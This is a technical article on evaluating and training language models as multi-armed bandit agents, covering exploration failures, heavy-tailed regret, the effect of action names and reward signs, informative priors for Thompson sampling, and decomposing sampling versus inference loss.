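Training a language model on bandit problems can lower its average regret and also make it more likely to abandon the best arm. Chen and colleagues reported both effects in *When Greedy Wins* after training two small open models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five-armed instances. Each prompt contained a summarised history, and the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing.

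Except where noted, the results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained and tested on arms with normally distributed rewards. In each instance, the means of the five arms are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward is the chosen arm's mean plus noise with variance 1. An agent that always chose the best arm would average a reward of about 1.16 per round.

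### Copying UCB and learning from rewards

One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Chen and colleagues took 32,768 decisions made by UCB and wrote a response for each one, calculating every arm's UCB score and choosing the arm with the highest.

The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the model plays and the training makes choices that earned a high signal more likely. At each of 500 training steps, the model played 64 new instances for 50 rounds. Chen and colleagues compared three signals:

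- The original reward is the payout itself. It is noisy, because a single draw from an arm with a mean of 0 beats one from an arm with a mean of 1 about 24% of the time.
- The strategic reward is 1 − Δ/Δₘₐₓ, the rescaled gap of the chosen arm. It removes the payout noise, but the experimenter must know the true means.
- The algorithmic reward is 1 if the model chooses the arm that UCB would choose from the same history, and 0 otherwise. The model never sees UCB's calculation, so it has to find its own way of matching the choices.

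With the original and strategic rewards, a choice also earned credit for later rewards, discounted by 5% per round. A point earned 14 rounds later counted for about half, and one earned 50 rounds later counted for 8%. With the algorithmic reward, a choice earned no credit for later rewards.

Other researchers have trained models on similar signals. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) fine-tunes a model on the optimal policy's actions in each training task. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) cites a finding by Park and colleagues (2025) that training on regret can help a model adapt when it acts alone.

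### Results over 300 rounds

Chen and colleagues tested each agent on 64 instances for 300 rounds, six times the training length. Their UCB used the bonus 0.5 √(ln t / n). The last two columns count suffix failures, the runs in which the agent never chose the best arm from round 50 or round 150 onward.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Best arm, 300 rounds | Failures from round 50 | Failures from round 150 |
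|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 67.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0% | 0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB's play | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Original reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
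| Strategic reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Algorithmic reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% | 9.4% |

Over the first 50 rounds, greedy and UCB earned the same average reward, although greedy had already permanently stopped choosing the best arm in a quarter of its runs. This difference showed in the average rewards only later, when UCB moved ahead by 0.03.

The model trained to match UCB's choices ended with a higher average reward than UCB and chose the best arm more often, but it had twice as many failures. The untrained model had no failures but earned the least reward. It kept spreading its choices across the arms, choosing the one with the highest average reward so far in only 65% of rounds, compared with 97% for the model trained to match UCB.

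The untrained model's share of best-arm choices followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution across runs. After training, in most runs the model chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely.

### Six failed runs against three

The failure rates of 9.4% and 4.7% correspond to six and three failed runs out of 64 per agent. Six failures are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 19%, and three with a rate of about 1% to 13%. Two agents with the same true rate would differ by at least three failures about half the time.

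The agents played the same 64 instances, which allows a sharper comparison, but still not a conclusive one. Even if the trained model also failed on all three instances where UCB failed, that would leave only three instances on which the trained model alone failed, and a split that one-sided happens by chance one time in four.

The trained model's lead in reward is just as uncertain. Payout noise alone gives each 64-run average a standard error of about 0.007, so the difference between two agents' averages has a standard error of about 0.01, the same size as the lead.

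There is better evidence that training made the 7-billion-parameter model fail more often. Six failures against none would happen by chance about 3% of the time, and all four trained versions had some failures. But a failed run on a random instance may have settled on an arm nearly as good as the best, and the failure rates don't measure how much reward those runs lost.

Training can also reduce failures. The 3-billion model failed in 8 of 64 runs before training and in only one after training on the strategic reward, while its average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Training on the algorithmic reward raised its average further, to 0.95, but produced 11 failures. Before training, the 3-billion model chose the arm with the highest average 86% of the time in its first 50 rounds, compared with 49% for the 7-billion model.

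### A bonus that stops growing

The reasoning that the trained model wrote suggests how it came to abandon arms. In 98% of cases, the 7-billion model trained on the algorithmic reward gave the score as

average + C √(ln(n + 1) / n)

where n is the number of times it had chosen that arm. UCB has ln t in place of ln(n + 1), so the bonus of a neglected arm keeps rising as the rounds pass. In the altered formula, an arm's score changes only when the agent chooses it.

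Under the altered formula with C = 1, the value in a sample of the model's reasoning, an arm tried once has a bonus of 0.83 for the rest of the run. In Chen and colleagues' UCB, the bonus for such an arm passes 0.83 at round 16 and reaches 1.19 by round 300. Suppose the best arm's only reward so far was 0.9 below the average of the leading arm, which the agent has chosen ever since. UCB would try the best arm again at about round 70. Under the altered formula, the agent would try it again only if the leading arm's average fell.

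Chen and colleagues' UCB can also neglect an arm for a very long time. If the shortfall were 1.5 instead of 0.9, UCB would not try the arm again until after round 8,000, so in a 300-round test it would look just like an agent that had permanently stopped choosing the arm.

The model also miscalculated bonuses in the printed sample. It gave 0.693 for an arm tried once, which is ln 2 without the square root, and 0.040 instead of 0.26 for an arm tried 60 times. These errors did not affect its choice, because the leading arm was far ahead.

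When Chen and colleagues trained the model on 0/1 rewards, it learned a different formula, average + C/√n. Krishnamurthy and colleagues and *DORA Explorer* used a UCB of the same form as a reference, so an agent that followed this formula in those studies would be playing UCB exactly.

The correct UCB formula appeared in the model's reasoning early in training, but with errors in the logarithms and square roots. Chen and colleagues suggest that training penalised the formula because of the faulty arithmetic. The algorithmic reward also scores greedy play highly, because UCB itself chose the arm with the highest average in 83% of its first 50 rounds and 95% of all 300. A model that always did so would disagree with UCB only in the rounds where UCB explores.

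The short training runs probably made this worse. Greedy gets as much reward as UCB over 50 rounds, so a model that learns from 50-round runs loses little by giving up on an arm too early. The greedier behavior hurt performance when Chen and colleagues raised the reward variance to 3 and 5 and drew the means from the narrow range between 0 and 1. In those tests the trained models explored too little, and the one trained on the original reward began to do slightly better than the others.

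### Training that increased exploration

Reinforcement learning made a different model explore more. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters in runs of 50 rounds. It measured action coverage, the share of arms the agent has tried at least once. With ten arms, before reinforcement learning, the smallest model covered 40% and the larger two covered 65%, and coverage stopped growing after about ten rounds.

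The largest model often failed to explore even when it had correctly calculated that it should. Schmied and colleagues prompted it to calculate UCB scores and act on them, and its calculation identified the correct arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

When the 2-billion model was then trained on the payouts, its coverage fell at first but was 12% higher by the end, and its regret went down. Adding a bonus of 1 point for choosing an untried arm during training raised coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Fine-tuning on UCB's play gave about the same regret as UCB.

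These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, partly because the small Gemma model started out exploring very little, like the small Qwen model. Coverage also differs from suffix failure because it detects arms that the agent never tries, but not arms that it tries once and wrongly drops. The greedy policy tries every arm once and so always reaches 100% coverage, yet it failed in 16 of Chen and colleagues' 64 runs.

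The same difference affects another experiment by Schmied and colleagues, in which the agent had to try every arm once before choosing freely. The 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's regret. But a model that simply played greedily after the forced trials would also come close to UCB over 50 rounds, so the result is weak evidence that the model can explore. With 20 arms, the untrained 9- and 27-billion-parameter models had lower regret than UCB, which spends 20 of its 50 rounds trying each arm once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short run.

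### Why the lowest averages come with heavy tails

Standard bandit algorithms have a similar weakness. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied policies that reach the Lai–Robbins bound and so have the lowest possible expected regret over long runs. They proved that with normally distributed rewards, the probability that such a policy's regret exceeds a large value x is roughly

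P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x up to a fixed share of T. The approximation describes only how fast the probability falls, not its exact size. At this rate, a run ten times as long is a tenth as likely to fail, but the failure costs ten times as much. Rare failures therefore add about as much to expected regret each time the horizon grows tenfold, which is logarithmic growth. A distribution whose extreme values become rare this slowly has a heavy tail.

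Most large losses begin with bad luck on the best arm. Take two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, and suppose the better one pays 0 several times in a row. The policy needs enough zeros to set the arm aside for the rest of the run, roughly the number n at which an arm with a mean of 0.4 would produce such a streak with probability 1/T:

0.6ⁿ = 1/T

For T = 1,000, n is about 14. The better arm produces n zeros in a row with probability 0.4ⁿ, or T^(−1.79). The opposite mistake, overrating the inferior arm, would require that arm to yield rewards above its mean for a large share of the run, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T.

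The power −1.79 is called the tail exponent, and a value closer to zero means failures become rare more slowly. For normally distributed rewards it is −1, whatever the gap between the two best arms. For 0/1 rewards it is below −1 but approaches −1 as that gap shrinks.

A policy that explores too little for the noise it faces has an even heavier tail. Fan and Glynn show that, with two arms, a UCB policy that assumes a noise variance of σ² when the true variance is σ₀² has a tail exponent of −σ²/σ₀². The UCB policy in Chen and colleagues' test used a bonus suited to a noise variance of 1/8, but the true variance was 1. Its exponent on two such arms would be −1/8, so a run ten times longer would reduce the probability of failure by only about a quarter. Expected regret would eventually grow almost linearly. The trained model therefore beat a reference policy whose short-run reward came at the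 expense of long-run safety. Thompson sampling explored more in the same test and had no failures, but it earned much less over the first 50 rounds.

Rewards that come in streaks have a similar effect. Fan and Glynn give the example of a best arm that gives a reward of 1 in 80% of rounds, with a gap of 0.1. The tail exponent is −1.34 if the rewards are independent. If the arm instead gives 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0, the long-run mean is the same but the exponent is −0.58.

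More exploration makes the tail lighter. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying UCB's exploration by 1 + b changes the exponent from −1 to −(1 + b), but also multiplies the long-run expected regret by 1 + b. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, prove that no policy can both have logarithmic expected regret on every instance and make linear regret exponentially unlikely. A policy with worst-case expected regret of order √(T ln T) can make linear regret exponentially unlikely. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) examines the same trade-off, including in some problems where rewards change over time.

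### Quantiles, worst-decile regret and histograms

Simchi-Levi and colleagues also simulated policies with nearly equal average rewards but very different risks. They used four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 5,000 runs of 500 rounds for each policy. Always choosing the best arm would earn 400 points on average. UCB averaged 360.3 points with one bonus setting, and their new policy averaged 361.1 with one of its settings.

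In a histogram of the total reward from each run, some of UCB's runs cluster near 200 and 300 points, where the policy stuck with the arm of mean 0.4 or 0.6. The new policy's rewards lie close together in a single group.

The averages can hide many failed runs. On a two-armed instance with means of 0.2 and 0.8, UCB with the smallest bonus averaged about 350 points. If every run had earned either 400 or 100 points, about one in six would have failed.

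Suppose two agents each play 300 rounds on the standard instance. The steady agent's regret is spread evenly between 15 and 25 across runs. The bold agent's regret is between 9 and 19 in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, it abandons the best arm after round 10 and loses 58 points.

| Regret over 300 rounds | Steady agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.0 | 18.4 |
| Median | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| 75th percentile | 22.5 | 17.3 |
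| 90th percentile | 24.0 | 19.0 |
| 95th percentile | 24.5 | 58.0 |
| Mean of the worst tenth of runs | 24.5 | 58.0 |

The bold agent looks better on the first four measures, including the 90th percentile, which falls just below the failed runs. Worst-decile regret, the average over the worst tenth of runs, is safer than a single percentile because it includes every run beyond the cut-off. If only 5% of runs failed, worst-decile regret would still be well above the other runs' regret, while the 90th percentile would not reveal the failures.

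Estimating these measures takes many runs, because the worst tenth of 64 runs is only six runs and the worst tenth of ten runs is one. With so few runs, plotting every run as a point is more informative.

Box plots can also hide failures. Chen and colleagues used them to compare regret, with a box around the middle half of the runs and whiskers reaching up to 1.5 times the box's length beyond it. The box would look the same however much the worst six of 64 runs lost. The appendix charts also omit points beyond the whiskers, so runs that lost far more than the rest would not appear there.

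### When the average is enough

The bold agent is still the better choice if only the total over many runs matters. Its mean of 18.4 already includes the failures. A company that runs 1,000 separate advertising campaigns of 300 rounds each would lose about 1,600 fewer points with it, and the bad campaigns would hardly be noticeable in the total. Chen and colleagues similarly say that whether their trained models are suitable depends on whether average performance matters more than the worst case in a given application.

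A hospital running a single trial, however, faces a one-in-ten chance of giving nearly every patient an inferior treatment. It might reasonably accept 1.6 more points of expected regret to avoid that risk.

The bold agent's advantage in mean regret also depends on the horizon. Suppose both agents keep playing after round 300, and the steady agent's regret grows at the Lai–Robbins rate of 9.9 ln T. The bold agent's failed runs keep losing 0.2 points per round, so even if its successful runs lose nothing more, its mean regret overtakes the steady agent's at about round 950.

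## How action names and reward values change a model's score

Renaming the red button "Highest Reward" would not change the choices made by greedy, UCB or Thompson sampling, because their formulas use only counts and rewards. A language model also reads the names of the arms, the story around the task and the size and sign of the rewards. It has learned associations with all of these from its training text, so it may favour an arm before trying any. Austin and colleagues call such expectations semantic priors. Comparing the model's regret with UCB's assumes that both face the same problem, but the model has extra information, some of which may be false.

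### Names as information

The effect of names first appeared in a harder kind of bandit problem, where the best arm depends on a new text each round. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) gave models texts such as bank customers' questions and asked them to choose one of up to 150 categories. The only feedback was whether each choice was right. With the original category names, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2% to 72.2% accuracy on a set of 77 banking categories.

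With every name replaced by a meaningless one such as "label5", the models still learned but reached lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 0.8% to 27.6% on a task with 150 categories. Without feedback on their choices, the models did not improve, so the gain came from the rewards.

The names in these experiments were always accurate, so they could only help the model. Austin and colleagues also tested misleading names by giving appealing names to low-reward arms.

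### Three arms under four sets of names

Their arms had mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and each run lasted ten rounds. In the main results the rewards had no noise, so an arm paid the same amount every time. The arms had one of four kinds of name:

- random strings, such as "f4tjo5";
- adjectives, such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive";
- ranks: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward";
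- names that call for knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert".

In the helpful condition, the best arm had the best-sounding name, and in the misleading condition, it swapped names with the worst arm. The prompt described the task as a bandit problem, as a farmer choosing a field, or as a website recommending clothes to a user in a stated climate. World-knowledge names appeared only in the farming and clothing scenarios.

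The table gives normalised regret, where 0 means the agent chose the best arm in every round and 1 means it chose the worst arm in every round. Each cell shows the score for the helpful version, then the score for the misleading one. Random strings and UCB1 have no helpful or misleading versions. Each language model score is an average over ten runs.

| Agent and names | Bandit | Farm | Clothing |
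|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B, world knowledge | – | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B, adjectives | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B, random strings | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, ranks | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, world knowledge | – | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, adjectives | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
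| OLMo-3.1 32B, random strings | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, ranks | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, world knowledge | – | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, adjectives | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, random strings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB1 scores 0.15 because it tries each arm once. It loses 25 points on the middle arm and 50 on the worst, a total of 75 out of a possible 500. After that it always chooses the best arm, because its bonus of about 2 points is much smaller than the 25-point gaps between arms. Any agent that scores below 0.15 has therefore left at least one inferior arm untried in some of its runs. Qwen scored 0.00 with helpful ranks, so it chose the best arm in all ten rounds of all ten runs.

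The same habit leads to very poor choices when the names are misleading. OLMo's 1.00 in the clothing scenario means it chose the worst arm all 100 times. Because it never tried another arm, it had no other reward to compare with its 25 points, and so no evidence that the name was misleading.

Gemini usually tried all three arms early and scored the same as UCB1, whatever the names. The exception was clothing with world-knowledge names. In one run the user was in a cold climate, and the arms were a flannel shirt (25 points), a midweight T-shirt (50) and a tank top (75). By the sixth choice, Gemini had seen the T-shirt beat the flannel shirt, which was evidence against its assumption that warmer clothes would score higher in the cold. It still dismissed the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and went back to the flannel shirt in the next round. An agent that never tries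 the tank top cannot score better than 0.5, so Gemini's average of 0.56 suggests that it never tried the tank top in many of its runs.

Misleading ranks also affected Gemini more when there were more arms. In the bandit scenario, its regret rose from 0.27 with three arms to 0.60 with five, and on average it tried fewer than three of the five.

The differences between models may come partly from how much reasoning each was allowed. Austin and colleagues limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per choice and set no limit for Gemini.

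Ten runs are enough to establish the largest effects. The standard error of Qwen's 0.79 is at most about 0.13, so chance does not explain its distance from 0.00, though it could easily explain the difference between 0.29 and 0.34. The noise-free rewards are a more serious limit, because trying each arm once reveals the best one. The results in the main table therefore show whether a model tries the arms, but hardly show whether it can learn from unreliable evidence. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 left Qwen's score with misleading ranks at 0.87, but even with that noise, a single draw from each of the two best arms ranks them correctly 92% of the time.

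### Negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also ran the task with means of −25, −50 and −75, which is the same problem with 100 points subtracted from every reward. UCB1 makes the same choices in both versions because subtracting the same amount from every average does not change which arm has the highest score.

The language models behaved very differently. With misleading ranks, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 in the bandit scenario and from 0.90 to 0.15 in the clothing scenario, and OLMo's fell from 1.00 to 0.38 in the clothing scenario. Gemini's regret with misleading world-knowledge names fell from 0.56 to 0.27. OLMo's regret also fell when the names meant nothing, from 0.47 to 0.14 in the farm scenario. But helpful names became less useful. With helpful ranks in the bandit scenario, Qwen's regret rose from 0.00 to 0.15 because it now tested the other arms.

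A further experiment varied the first reward to find the point where a model's behaviour changes. The program made the first choice for the model, picking the arm with the most attractive name, and returned a reward between −2 and 2. It then recorded whether the model switched arms on its next choice. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often when the reward was below zero. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

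Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have learned from their training text what scale of reward to expect, and that a negative number means something is wrong. A simpler mechanism would produce much the same result. An agent that expects about 0 from an untried arm will stay with an arm that gives 25 and leave one that gives −25. Greedy does this too if its averages start at 0 and it isn't forced to try each arm first. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one the sign of the rewards can determine whether a model appears to explore.

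### Reward scale affects UCB1 as well

The choice of scale can also change the reference policy's score. Austin and colleagues repeated the language model tests with every reward divided by 100, but reported UCB1 only for the large rewards. UCB1's guarantee assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and on that scale its bonus of about 2 is eight times the gap of 0.25 between arms. In ten noise-free rounds, UCB1 would choose the best arm five times, the middle arm three times and the worst arm twice, for a normalised regret of 0.35 instead of 0.15.

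Qwen scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on the small reward scale and 0.15 or 0.16 on the large one when the actions were named with random strings. It would therefore tie with UCB1 on one scale and beat it easily on the other, despite playing almost the same way on both. Before comparing scores, an experimenter should rescale UCB1's rewards to a fixed range or report its score at several bonus sizes.

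### Warnings and instructions

The model's score also changes when the prompt includes the warning that "action names may be misleading", or that warning plus the instruction "Make sure to explore". With misleading ranks in the bandit scenario, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.47 with the warning and to 0.25 with both sentences. With helpful ranks, the two sentences raised regret from 0.00 to 0.17.

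The warning alone did not work reliably. With misleading world-knowledge names in the farm scenario, it raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45. The instruction to explore worked more consistently, but following it does not show that a model can judge when exploring is worthwhile.

Naming the task as a bandit problem may also affect the score. With random strings as action names, OLMo tried 2.5 of the three arms on average when the prompt described a three-armed bandit problem, compared with 1.4 in the farm scenario and 1.2 in the clothing scenario. Its regret was 0.29 with the bandit prompt and 0.47 in the other two scenarios, close to the 0.5 of random choice. In those two scenarios, OLMo usually picked one arm and stayed with it, which gives the same average regret as random choice when the names carry no information. The scenarios differ in more than the word "bandit", so the comparison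 does not isolate its effect.

### When trusting the names pays

There is a good case for letting a model use its prior knowledge. People choose a language model over UCB largely because it was trained on text about crops, clothes and diseases, and real names are seldom random or reversed. A farmer, for example, does not need to spend a season planting in a desert to learn that it yields little. On this view, a test with misleading names measures performance under conditions that are rare in practice. Misleading rank names are an especially harsh test because they amount to false statements in the prompt.

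The objection is that this score doesn't measure learning from feedback. Qwen scored 0.00 with helpful ranks, which is better than UCB1's 0.15, but it would have scored the same if the program had hidden every reward. As Austin and colleagues point out, a model that does well because its associations fit the test may fail without warning in a job where they don't.

How accurate the names must be depends on the horizon. Suppose the names are right with probability q and otherwise reversed. An agent that trusts them completely has an average normalised regret of 1 − q. An agent that tries all three noise-free arms once and then chooses the best loses 75 points out of 50T, which is 1.5/T. Trusting the names is therefore better only if

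q > 1 − 1.5/T

Over ten rounds, relying on the names beats testing the actions only if the names are right more than 85% of the time. Over 100 rounds, they must be right more than 98.5% of the time, because the same small loss of reward from testing is spread over more rounds. Noisy rewards increase that loss and so lower both thresholds.

### Giving Thompson sampling the same knowledge

The comparison is fairer if the reference policy has the same information as the language model. Thompson sampling can use that information as a prior. Instead of starting every arm at Beta(1, 1), the experimenter might start an arm with a promising name at Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 0.8 and is equivalent to having already observed seven successes and one failure. An arm with a discouraging name could start at Beta(2, 8), which has a mean of 0.2.

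The table shows the effect on the first choice between two arms.

| Prior for the better arm | Prior for the worse arm | Chance of choosing the better arm first |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 50% |
| Beta(8, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 80% |
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(8, 2) | 20% |
| Beta(8, 2) | Beta(2, 8) | 99.8% |
| Beta(2, 8) | Beta(8, 2) | 0.2% |

Suppose the arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4. In the third row, where the name only makes the worse arm look good, Thompson sampling recovers quickly, trying the better arm within three rounds in more than half its runs. In the last row, where the better arm also looks bad, about half the runs never try it in the first 30 rounds. Those runs lose 30 × 0.2 = 6 points, compared with 3 for choosing at random. The low expectation for the better arm causes most of the loss, because an agent can correct it only by trying that arm.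 Misleading names kept OLMo on the worse arm in the same way.

The regret that a wrong prior can cause is known up to a constant factor in a simple case. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies an agent given two possible descriptions of two arms, only one of them true. If the prior gives the true description a small probability p, the worst-case regret over T steps is of order √(T/p). If p is close to 1, it is of order √((1 − p)T). Lowering p from 1/2 to 1/50 multiplies the first expression by five, and raising it from 1/2 to 49/50 divides the second by five.

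Their hard case for a poor prior has one arm that pays 1 with probability 1/2 under both descriptions. The other arm is slightly better under the true description and slightly worse under the false one. An agent that believes the false description keeps choosing the first arm, which gives it no evidence about the second, so its mistake can last a long time.

An agent with a bad enough prior can keep choosing the wrong arm for the whole run. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes an agent choosing between safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that succeed either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time. The agent's prior gives each risky arm a 1/T² chance of being good, where T is the number of rounds. Over 100 rounds, it would have about a 1% chance of trying a given risky arm. If one of them is in fact good, the agent loses a quarter of a point per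 round for the rest of the run.

### Where the prior should come from

The experimenter could ask the language model for its estimate of each arm before the first round and turn the answers into priors. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, did this on a comics platform that shows readers' comments to attract new readers. GPT-4.1 scored each comment, and a score of μ became the prior

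Beta(1 + 40μ, 1 + 40(1 − μ))

with the counts rounded to whole numbers. The score therefore counted as much as 40 real showings of the comment. They compared two such priors with Beta(1, 1) over four weeks, with about 595,000 users in each group.

One prior adjusted the scores for the reader's gender, and the other favoured comments that expressed what was distinctive about a comic. Both came from the same procedure, with the same language model and the same strength of 40. For comments that readers had already seen 10 to 49 times, the gender prior raised the click rate by 9.5% and the other prior raised it by 7.8%. Over all comments, the gender prior's gain of 1.5% could have been due to chance, while the other prior lowered clicks by 5.7%.

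The gains for rarely shown comments may not come entirely from the model's reading of them. Readers clicked on only about 1.8% of comments, whereas Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 50%, so any prior with a lower mean would be closer to the truth. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) similarly notes that a uniform prior for advertisements raises regret if the experimenter already knows that click rates are low, and that Beta(1, 100) would be a better choice. An experimenter who knows the general level of the rewards should include it in the reference policy's prior, because a policy with Beta(1, 1) can lack this information, which has nothing to do with names.

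The quality of the prior also depends on the prompt used to elicit it. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports that when a prompt is poorly framed, a language model's predictions can increase a bandit algorithm's regret even if the model knows the subject. If the reference policy's prior comes from a weak prompt, the language model will look better against that policy than it should.

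A partly wrong prior can still help. Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, proposed training a bandit algorithm on preferences generated by a language model before it interacts with real users. *Robustness of LLM Initialized Bandits for Recommendation Under Noisy Priors* tested this idea with some of the generated preferences deliberately reversed. The pretraining still helped with up to 30% reversed, lost its advantage at around 40% and did harm beyond 50%.

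Over a long run, a weak prior makes little difference. Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala (2026), in *Structure, Not Belief*, tested a form of Thompson sampling that picks several arms in each round, over 2,500 rounds. Adding five imaginary successes to each arm that a simulated adviser recommended did not change regret, even when the adviser was always right. In a ten-round test, five imaginary successes would outweigh most of the real evidence.

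Another way to equalise the information is to convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A bandit algorithm can then learn which embeddings tend to go with high rewards. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, found that simple algorithms using embeddings matched or exceeded the accuracy of language model agents at a fraction of the cost. Language models did better on some film recommendation tasks where the reward depended on the text. In one of these tasks, a language model also set the rewards, so the agent may have had an advantage from sharing that model's associations.

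### Neutral, shuffled and reversed names

Even without an informed reference policy, an experimenter can find out how much of a model's score comes from the action names by changing the names and keeping the arms the same.

Neutral names, such as random strings, remove most of the information, so the score with neutral names is the one to compare with UCB1's. In the bandit scenario, Qwen scores 0.16 with neutral names, 0.00 with helpful ranks and 0.79 with misleading ranks. A model may still favor some random strings for unknown reasons, so Austin and colleagues drew new ones for every run.

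Reversing the action names shows how much a model relies on its expectations when the evidence contradicts them. Gemini scored 0.15 with adjectives whether or not they were reversed, so the adjectives did not affect its exploration. With clothing names, its score went from 0.07 to 0.56 when the names were reversed, which shows strong reliance on its expectations, although 0.07 alone looks like excellent play.

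Shuffling keeps the natural wording of the names but assigns them to arms at random in each run, so over many runs a name carries no information. An agent that trusts the names completely has an average normalised regret of 0.5, the same as random choice. This average combines lucky and unlucky assignments, so a report should also give the score for each assignment.

The order of the arms in the prompt needs shuffling separately. Wang and colleagues observed models' habit of sticking to one of two equally good planets, and this habit came from the order of the options.

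A reference policy that is given extra information needs its own control. Kakaria and colleagues also gave Thompson sampling the adviser's grouping of similar arms, so that arms in the same group tended to get high or low draws together. This lowered regret by 13.9% when the groups were accurate and by 13.8% when they were random. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from making the draws less independent, which reduced exploration, rather than from knowing which arms were alike.

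## Separating information gathering from inference and arithmetic

A language model can lose reward in a bandit problem for at least four reasons. It may gather the wrong evidence, for example by never trying the best arm. It may draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. It may follow a sensible rule but make arithmetic errors. It may also reply without naming a valid arm. If a model has a regret of 14 on the standard instance and UCB has 9, any of these could explain the difference, and each needs a different remedy. For example, a hint about exploring will not help a model that cannot average ten numbers.

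Researchers separate these causes of regret by replacing one part of the agent at a time. They might supply the evidence, do the calculation, or compare the agent's choice with the best possible choice on the same evidence. They use the resulting drop in regret to estimate how much the replaced part contributed.

### Invalid replies

The effect of invalid replies on regret depends on how the experimenter handles them. Suppose a model would choose the best arm in every round of the standard instance, but 10 of its 100 replies are unreadable. If an unreadable reply earns nothing, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model loses 6 points. If the program chooses a random arm instead, as in Schmied and colleagues' experiment, the model loses only 1.6 points. If the program repeats the question until it gets a valid answer, the model loses nothing.

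Random replacement can also hide a failure to explore. Suppose another model settles on an inferior arm in round one and gives invalid replies 10% of the time. In the second half of a 100-round run, the program would replace about five replies with random choices, and in 64% of runs at least one of these would be the best arm. The suffix failure rate would then be 36%, even though the model itself never chose the best arm.

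### Sampling first, answering afterwards

Guiomar and colleagues designed a task in which gathering evidence earns no reward. The agent sees four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show each colour half the time. In each of 2 to 15 sampling rounds, the agent presses a button and sees a colour. The program hides up to three buttons at random in each round, so the agent cannot always press the one it would choose. After the last round, the agent names the button that favours red, and it is scored only on this answer.

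Forty-six people each completed 100 games on a graphical version of the task. Each language model played at least 1,400 games of a text version in each setting. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The task is small enough to solve exactly. The only relevant history in a game is how often each button has shown each colour, which gives 490,314 possible states. Guiomar and colleagues worked backwards from the final answer to find the best choice in every state. This policy succeeds in 41.7% of games with two sampling rounds, 83.4% of games with 15, and 67.8% on average over all lengths. People succeeded in about 61% of games.

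To find out where an agent falls short, they kept the samples it had collected and let a program give the most probable answer. This produces a success rate between the optimal policy's and the agent's own, and splits the shortfall in two:

sampling loss = optimal success − success of the best answer on the agent's samples

inference loss = success of the best answer on the agent's samples − agent's actual success

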